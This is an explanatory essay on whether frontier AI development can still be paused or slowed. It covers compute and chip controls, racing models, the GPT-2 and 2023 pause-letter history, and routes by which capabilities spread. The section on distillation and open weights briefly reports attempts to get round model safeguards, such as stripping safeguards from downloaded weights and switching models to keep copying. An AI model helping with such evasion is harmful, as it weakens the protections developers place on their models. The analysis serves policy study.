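# Whether frontier AI development can still be slowed now that its capabilities have spread

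## What would be slowed, and why might it be too late?

Frontier AI models are the most generally capable AI models at a given time. The leading developers, the few companies that build them first, are mainly American in 2026 and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The followers, who include the main Chinese AI companies, reach the same level some months later. Proposals to pause or slow frontier development go back to at least 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading developers took up the idea.

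A common reply to calls for slowing frontier AI development is that it is too late. Too many companies and countries can now build such systems, the argument goes, so any that hold back only leave the work to others. American politicians tend to focus on competition with China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

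### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers train it on examples instead of programming its abilities directly, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training refines the result, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, engineers connect the model to tools such as a web browser so it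 can carry out tasks. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Much of that money is spent on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI. Models used to improve mainly through larger pre-training runs. More of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each question, which takes extra compute whenever the model is used.

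The final training run behind a released model is also a small part of what a company spends on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs behind released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings disclose their spending, the share was 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error bars, but all three suggest that most of the cost lies in finding out what works. A limit on only the large final runs would therefore allow a lot of research to continue.

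Of these inputs, chips look like the best one for a slowdown to target. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, points out in a 2026 essay that the supply chain for the most advanced chips has very few companies in it, such as ASML and TSMC, and that AI companies run these chips in large data centres that need a great deal of power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. Governments could plausibly monitor the places where new frontier models are trained, but once copies of a dangerous model are out, they would have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

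Rules on access to data could hold up pre-training as well. Methods are much harder to control, because developing them takes researchers and experiments but no factory. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and the estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the number of people who matter to frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. Monitoring them would help less if AI systems took over most of the research. According to the same paper, no one has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research.

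### What form a slowdown could take

A pause stops the work that raises frontier capability but leaves existing models in use. Pacing keeps progress below its maximum speed without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for pacing and rules out a halt to training (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

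Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company can pause alone. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead by pausing to work on safety and resuming before anyone passes it, which gives it only as much time as a follower would need to catch up at current rates. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it, but this reduces the risks from the remaining developers only through whatever safety research the company goes on to share.

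If all the leading developers paused or slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, though all might lose ground to the followers. Leicht and Singer (2026) describe what this would require in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment interview. The companies would have to agree on a standard for what counts as slow, and someone would have to check that they kept to it. The government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refused to take part.

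A single country could also impose pacing on every developer within its borders. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out four possible rules from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- a temporary pause on frontier improvements, with all compute serving customers;
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, 70% and 25% in the group's example, which leaves 5% for everything else;
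- a delay, nine months in the example, on the models that a company may use for AI research;
- a ceiling on risk for outside assessors to enforce, in the example a 1% existential risk per company per month.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation because governments already require aircraft builders and drug companies to prove safety to a neutral body before they proceed, but no such body has authority over rival states.

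An international agreement would therefore need its own checks. In the version that Barnett examines, states ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They also restrict research that would undermine the ban and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises, has a longer timetable, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

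### Feasible in what sense?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues in the same passage for slowing it down. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what "infeasible" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that nobody could enforce a slowdown because cheats would hide chips or research, that the companies and governments concerned would never agree to one, or that it would not delay anything because progress would continue elsewhere.

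A plan can overcome one objection and fail on another. A company can pause its own work without anyone else's consent or enforcement, but this may delay the field very little. A treaty between the United States and China with thorough inspections could delay it a great deal, if the two ever signed it. A strong coalition might even enforce limits on countries that had not agreed to them. The objections still affect each other, as Carlsmith observes, because people are less likely to set up a scheme they expect to fail.

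"Too late" also means something different for each complaint. On enforcement, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Losing track of existing chips is rated difficult to reverse, and states' refusal to accept inspection is rated reversible. These are one researcher's judgements, but the ordering is plausible because a government can change its mind, while nobody can take back a published method. Barnett concludes that governments may be running out of time but can still act.

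### The argument in steps

The claim that it is too late is mainly a claim about delay. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Many actors can now build systems near the frontier.
2. Some of them will not stop.
3. Those who continue will advance about as fast without the leading developers.
4. So a slowdown by the willing changes little.

There is good evidence that capabilities spread. In its round-up of findings from 2025, Epoch AI judged that anything the best models can do is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It expected this to happen through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Amodei himself writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI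 Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. This evidence doesn't show how many developers could have reached the same level without a stronger model to learn from. If only a handful could, the first premise is true of rebuilding frontier systems but doubtful for building them in the first place.

Public statements suggest that some will refuse to stop. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering", and that parts of the American industry do not support them either. Companies also have a financial incentive to continue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

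Still, the way a country behaves while its rivals race is weak evidence of what it would do if they stopped. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a government puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, at 60% if its rival does, and at 10% if neither rushes. The government has a strong reason to rush if its rival does, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the government may well prefer to hold back too. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race in either case. Supporting the second premise therefore requires evidence that those who refuse to slow down would still refuse if they could verify their rivals' restraint, and evidence that their refusal is conditional would undermine it. Leicht and Singer think China's position may well change as its companies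 see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The third premise, that the other developers would keep up their speed, is the weakest part of the argument. Carlsmith gives a calculation that seems to support it, based on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. On the wider range that Barnett cites, closing the tenfold gap would take between seven months and a little over two years. But the calculation assumes that methods would keep improving at the old rate after the leaders stopped producing them, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith expects the rate to fall if a pause significantly reduces research and the compute available for experiments. The calculation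 also covers only catching up with a paused leader, which is easier than overtaking it.

The opposing argument, which starts from that last difference, is that extending the frontier may still depend on a few companies with very large amounts of compute, even though the use of frontier capabilities is widespread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is about commercial competition rather than pauses, but it contains most of this argument. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking them, and invention seems to favour developers with more compute, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute. Modern language models and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. Copying can be fast, and several developers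 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. But copying and distillation both depend on the leaders' work, and Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the frontier halted. The longer catch-up time would be consistent with followers slowing down when leaders stop.

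The opposing argument also has weak points. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for other purposes, such as recommending content on social media, but its owners could switch some of it to frontier work if the leaders slowed down. The world's supply also keeps growing during a pause, as *Agreements Have a Clock* stresses, so a follower's current disadvantage may not last. Followers also make discoveries of their own. The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed notable algorithms, and Epoch AI guesses that it trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1. The third premise would be stronger if followers steadily made such discoveries without help from stronger models, and weaker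 if their progress dropped off whenever they lost access to the leaders' ideas and outputs.

How far the conclusion holds depends on who "the willing" are. The argument is strong against a pause by one company, and *Who Can Say No?* accepts that such a company could lose years of work without making the world safer. It holds against a joint pause by all the leading developers only if the third premise is true. An agreement binding both the United States and China would remove many of the actors that the second premise relies on, and the argument would then depend on smaller developers and secret projects.

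"Little" delay also needs to be specified as a length of time. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people treat any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, when real delays have finite lengths. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it for safety work. An opponent who accepts the first two premises therefore disagrees with Amodei about feasibility only if they expect a much shorter delay, such as a few weeks.

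## Was a coordinated slowdown easier in 2016 or 2019 than it is now?

A coordinated slowdown would have been easier in some ways in 2016 or 2019, because fewer organisations were building advanced AI and they had far less money at stake. But an agreement to slow down also needs something definite to restrict and a reason that its members accept, and both were hard to find then.

### The field in 2016

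Two laboratories were best known for aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled human. DeepMind, in London, had belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, of which its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. Many lesser-known groups had the same aim. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counted 45 projects and called the number a lower bound.

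Most researchers thought human-level AI was decades away. In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those they contacted (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. Respondents disagreed widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. Answers also depended on the wording. A subset who were asked a similar question about automating every occupation put the 50% date 122 years away.

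The same researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. But the median respondent had been in the field for six years, so by the typical forecast, the risky systems would arrive near the end of their career or after it. That was a reasonable case for funding safety research but a weak one for asking any particular laboratory to hold back.

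*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) did offer one theoretical argument for acting early. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

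Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against this, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

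1 − μ/(en),

falling to zero once μ reaches en. With μ and e both at 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

Information about capabilities raises the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. With μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams usually add danger, but they make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

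By these formulas, 2016 was a better time than 2026. Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to the first case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which route led to it. Every developer can now see roughly where it stands from product releases and published test scores. But the model is a limited guide to timing because it assumes a single finishing line and covers only teams that have no agreement. Members of an agreement would need some of the information that increases danger in the model, because they would have to know whether a rival was pulling ahead.

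### Promises and staged releases in 2019

OpenAI's 2018 charter warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." In the racing model, this amounts to merging two teams, which Armstrong and colleagues considered the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But the promise bound only OpenAI, let OpenAI judge whether the rival qualified for help, and did not require the rival to slow down.

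OpenAI has since moved away from the promise without formally withdrawing it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause in early 2023, and the charter containing it was still on the company's website in June 2026. But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, leaves the clause out, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to a coordinated slowdown than the clause was, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

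OpenAI also tried holding back a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions for fear that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI studied misuse with outside partners and talked to other groups building similar systems.

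Reproducing GPT-2 turned out to be easy. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August 2019 the company had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. One was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich working alone with computing time from a free research programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he withheld it after talking with other researchers. By August nobody had publicly released a model of that size, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

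OpenAI did not withhold the full GPT-2 for long. While it was still doing so, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a full-size copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling had built it, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. They argued that so many people could do the same that secrecy offered little protection, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues similarly argued that motivated people could replicate it anyway. The company had also found little misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that survey participants rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

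A few conversations with no legal force helped delay publication by several months. The restraint applied only to publishing, and the groups involved kept training models. It also depended on the cooperation of everyone who had a copy, which then cost $50,000 to obtain. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced".

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by OpenAI staff, describes how companies that would all prefer to be careful can still end up careless. One company cuts its safety work to go faster, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. Each finishes in about the position it would have had anyway, but with a more dangerous product. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation and liability hold them to minimum safety standards, and AI companies faced almost no such constraints in 2019.

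Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies escape this trap:

- they trust one another;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that breaks ranks gains little;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Developers had less to gain in 2019 from refusing to hold back. GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI lost no sales by withholding it, and the students who did not hold back gained only some attention. In 2026, a company that holds back can lose large contracts to a rival. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused in February to give the US administration unrestricted military use of its AI, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February to fill the gap. But in 2019, when the most advanced language model wrote passable fake news, it was much harder to believe that everyone would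 lose by not cooperating. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence only a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

### Tyre's question, seven years later

Also in 2019, Tyre, in *Does it become easier, or harder, for the world to coordinate*, asked whether time helps or hurts an agreement not to build AGI. He had a demanding kind in mind, in which every team able to build AGI waits until people know how to make it safe. He and those who replied gave four main reasons to expect it to get harder:

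- *Computing gets cheaper, so more groups can afford to build AGI.* This has happened for any fixed level of capability. At the frontier the opposite has happened, because spending on the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year.
- *More well-funded teams appear.* Tyre was fairly confident that if anyone built AGI within a year it would be DeepMind, and expected no team to have so clear a lead fifteen years later. DeepMind's lead was gone within four.
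- *As AI improves, more people see what it is worth.* This has clearly happened. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.
- *People give up distant benefits more easily than near ones.* The history of OpenAI's promise fits this. But people discount distant harms too, as another participant pointed out, so the approach of AGI could also make them more cautious.

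The reasons to expect it to get easier have a more mixed record:

- *More people accept that AGI is dangerous.* This has come true to a degree that few expected in 2019, and in 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown themselves. Tyre worried that a collapse in AI hype might discredit the concern, but no collapse came.
- *Safety research matures, so "wait until we have solved this problem" becomes a more convincing request.* This is partly true. Altman accepts the principle but does not say which problems OpenAI would have to solve.
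- *Laboratories get better at keeping secrets, so a team that waits need not fear theft or defecting staff.* Tyre was unsure about this, and one later case is discouraging. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.
- *Technology for monitoring developers improves.* Whether it has improved enough is a separate question, but large data centres are easier to find than a student's cloud account.

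One participant rejected the question, arguing that preventing AGI was impossible in 2019 and would stay impossible because stopping everyone from doing something valuable requires everyone to comply. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a slowdown of a year or two, which has to hold back only those who could otherwise advance the frontier in that time.

Three of the four reasons for pessimism have largely come true, compared with one of the four reasons for optimism. But the reasons are not equally important, because widespread belief in the danger is close to a precondition for any agreement, while several of the others only make an agreement harder.

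### From Grace's essay to the pause letter

Even among people who feared extinction from AI, slowing it down was a fringe idea until late 2022. In her essay that December, Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, described something close to a taboo against proposing it. People who readily took on designing a safe superintelligence dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious.

She replied that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. Biologists paused early experiments with recombinant DNA and then adopted guidelines that ruled some of them out. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or genetic enhancement, even in countries not bound by a treaty against them. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases are evidence that profitable technologies can be delayed, but weaker evidence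 that companies can be slowed in a race on which they have already spent billions.

Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race in the technical sense, using a game with invented numbers. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. This changes if any building has a probability p of destroying everything, in which case nobody takes anything and both players lose 10. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20p, which is negative when p is above 45%. If the other player builds, a player who abstains loses 10 and one who builds loses 1 + 10p on average, so building is still better until p reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, as in Carlsmith's example of two rival governments. Grace's own figure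 of 50% falls in this range.

The median researcher in 2016 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, far below the 45% threshold under which AI would be a plain arms race. But that threshold assumes a loss of 10 times the cost of building AI, and Grace herself says human extinction would be much worse than that. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, building alone stops being worthwhile at a probability just under 1%. From there up to 90%, a limit that doesn't change, a player has reason to hold back if sure that the other will. The 2016 median already falls in that range. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that even then players lacked assurance about their rivals rather than a reason to hold back, at least if they thought the danger was close enough to matter.

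Grace guessed, without much evidence, that persuading the ten most important laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown. The first public attempt came three months later, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter the week after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The letter asked all laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but no pause followed.

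The terms of the letter partly explain why. The limit was GPT-4, so OpenAI would have stood still while its competitors were free to catch up. The letter called for the pause to be verifiable, but no inspectors existed to check compliance, and no government took up the moratorium. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI has had to estimate even GPT-4's from the hardware and the length of the run. By the conditions that Askell and colleagues list, a company had a lot to lose by complying alone and a lot to gain by ignoring the letter.

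Musk's later actions support this reading. He founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Its Grok-3 model, released in February 2025, used over twenty times the training compute of GPT-4 and was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). His signature did little to constrain him, though this doesn't prove that he signed insincerely.

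### Counting developers and money

The number of projects that aim to build AGI is a poor measure of how much the field has grown. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives 72 projects across 37 countries for the institute's 2020 survey, up from 45 in Baum's earlier survey. But *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) notes that many of the additions were projects the earlier survey had missed.

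At the time of the pause letter, OpenAI was the only developer known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Google and the start-up Inflection had announced theirs by the end of 2023. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers, including ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute, would have affected one company at the time of the letter and a dozen a little over two years later.

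Fewer developers are at the frontier itself, because it kept moving. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only five of the 12 developers had a model estimated to have used at least a tenth of that: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of them American. Over the longer run, a median of three notable models a year have been within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and the number has risen only slowly. These figures measure compute, which is an imperfect guide to capability. DeepSeek is not on the list of 33, although its R1 was a serious competitor to OpenAI's reasoning models.

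| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | At least 45 projects aiming at AGI (Baum) | More than five groups able to reproduce GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 3 with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 above 10²⁵ FLOP, 5 of them near the largest run (mid-2025, Epoch AI) |
| Leading training runs | – | GPT-2, about $50,000 to reproduce (Gokaslan and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI) | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (2025, Epoch AI) |
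| Money | $1 billion in pledges to OpenAI | – | Anthropic's compute: $433 million in the year (Epoch AI) | Anthropic's compute: nearly $10 billion in one quarter (Epoch AI) |
| Concern | Median researcher gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome (Grace and colleagues) | OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2 for nine months (Solaiman and colleagues) | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | Heads of several leading developers call for a slowdown |

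The entries in a row do not always use the same measure, but the growth is far too large for that to matter much. Epoch AI estimates that, over the long run, spending on the hardware used for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, and the compute used in that run has grown 4.6-fold a year. Over three years, those rates multiply spending by about 27 and compute by nearly 100.

### What has become harder and what has become easier

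Money is the main reason to think a coordinated slowdown would be harder now. In 2019 a laboratory could delay a model's release by nine months at almost no cost. A company that now spends $10 billion a quarter on compute has to earn it back, and its investors, suppliers and customers all have an interest in the next model. Altman writes of buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". More countries also have developers now, and they would want an agreement to treat those developers fairly.

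The same spending has reduced the number of parties that would have to agree to a slowdown. In 2019 two students could match a leading language model, so a limit strict enough to stop GPT-2 would have had to cover university departments worldwide. A new frontier model now requires a large stock of specialised chips, which few companies make or own. Revenue is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The parties to a slowdown are easier to identify in 2026 than they were when 45 or more projects were pursuing AGI by unproven methods.

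In 2016, regulators would have had trouble deciding what to slow down. The best-known advance that year was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and a cautious regulator might well have restricted game-playing systems and left language models alone. The alternative was to restrict machine learning in general because of a danger that most of its researchers thought was decades away. In 2019, larger language models were a clearer target, but the concern was that people would use them to produce fake news and spam. Halting their development for that reason would have looked foolish once the misuse failed to appear, and could have made later warnings harder to believe.

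There is still a good argument that governments missed an easy opportunity to require developers to report any training run above a size that nobody had yet reached. Such a rule would have burdened no one in 2019, so few companies would have fought it, and by 2023 it would have supplied some of the verification that the pause letter lacked. Acting early had a real advantage here, because governments could have set up institutions before anyone had much to lose from them.

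The spring of 2023 was probably a better time for an actual halt than 2016 or 2019. One company was clearly ahead, GPT-4 had made the concern easy to understand, and Anthropic spent less on compute that whole year than it now spends in a week. But the letter's supporters had no way to check on laboratories and no government backing, and they would have lacked both even if there had been fewer developers.

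## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach other developers?

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Frontier capabilities reach the developers of these models by at least six routes. Leading developers or governments could close some of these routes, but only for models and methods that have not yet spread.

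### The routes

Capabilities spread most openly through publication, since others can try a method as soon as a developer describes it. Leading developers can keep their next methods secret, but followers also learn by using a finished product and working out how it was made. Followers publish a great deal themselves, which the leaders cannot control.

People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Companies can sue over stolen documents, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Companies can limit what any one person takes by restricting information internally, but this also slows their own research.

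As the compute needed for an older capability falls, developers with smaller budgets can reach it without help from the leaders. They can continue to do so as long as someone keeps improving methods or chips.

An open-weight release gives anyone who downloads it the whole model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then released the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can train away such a model's safeguards. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that most AI policy assumes that a few companies can control how people use their models, which is no longer true once the weights are public. A developer or its government can block the next release, but neither can recall copies of the last one. Models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn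 published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

Distillation is hard to prevent while a company sells access to its models. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks blocking it completely is almost impossible and restricting chip sales would do far more. Withholding a model seems to work. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes distillation by seven Chinese companies since February, all of it aimed at models on general sale. It saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Weaker measures partly shift distillation to other models. When safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model hindered Z.ai's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills, Z.ai switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model.

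Theft of the weights would give the thief a complete model with no delay. Good security can prevent such a theft but not reverse it. The known cases are less serious. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Anthropic's September report also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

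### The falling cost of a fixed capability

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives a newer figure from Moonshot, which measured K3 as about 2.5 times as efficient in its use of training compute as its predecessor, K2, released a year earlier. That figure covers only Moonshot's own models and leaves out any fall in the price of computing.

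At these two rates, the price of a training run that costs $100 million today would fall as follows:

| Annual fall in cost | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Moonshot's figure for K3) | $100 million | $40 million | $16 million | $6.4 million |
| Fourfold (the estimate that Kembery cites) | $100 million | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |

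The widest range Barnett cites runs up to sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $500 after three years, so the rate seems very unlikely to last. The figures also cover only the final run. A developer that already knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments that led to them.

Cheaper training helps the leading developers as well as their followers, so it does not by itself close the gap between them. Pilz, Heim and Brown, who study how computing power affects the spread of AI, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that developers with the most compute also get more out of it, so they reach new capabilities first.

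At the fourfold rate, a developer with $25 million could do next year what costs $100 million now. But a leader that spent $100 million next year would get what $400 million buys today. If it tripled that budget, in line with the long-run trend in spending on the largest training runs, it would get what $1.2 billion buys today. The follower would match the leader's old model but still be far behind its new one.

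### Measured delays

A lead is usually measured by how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's best one. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also combines several tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, about eight months behind the frontier.

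The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared models on cybersecurity alone. Clark reports that on its 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was larger on simulated break-ins, which require a model to combine many skills. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier even then.

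| Followers | Delay | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | May 2026 | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
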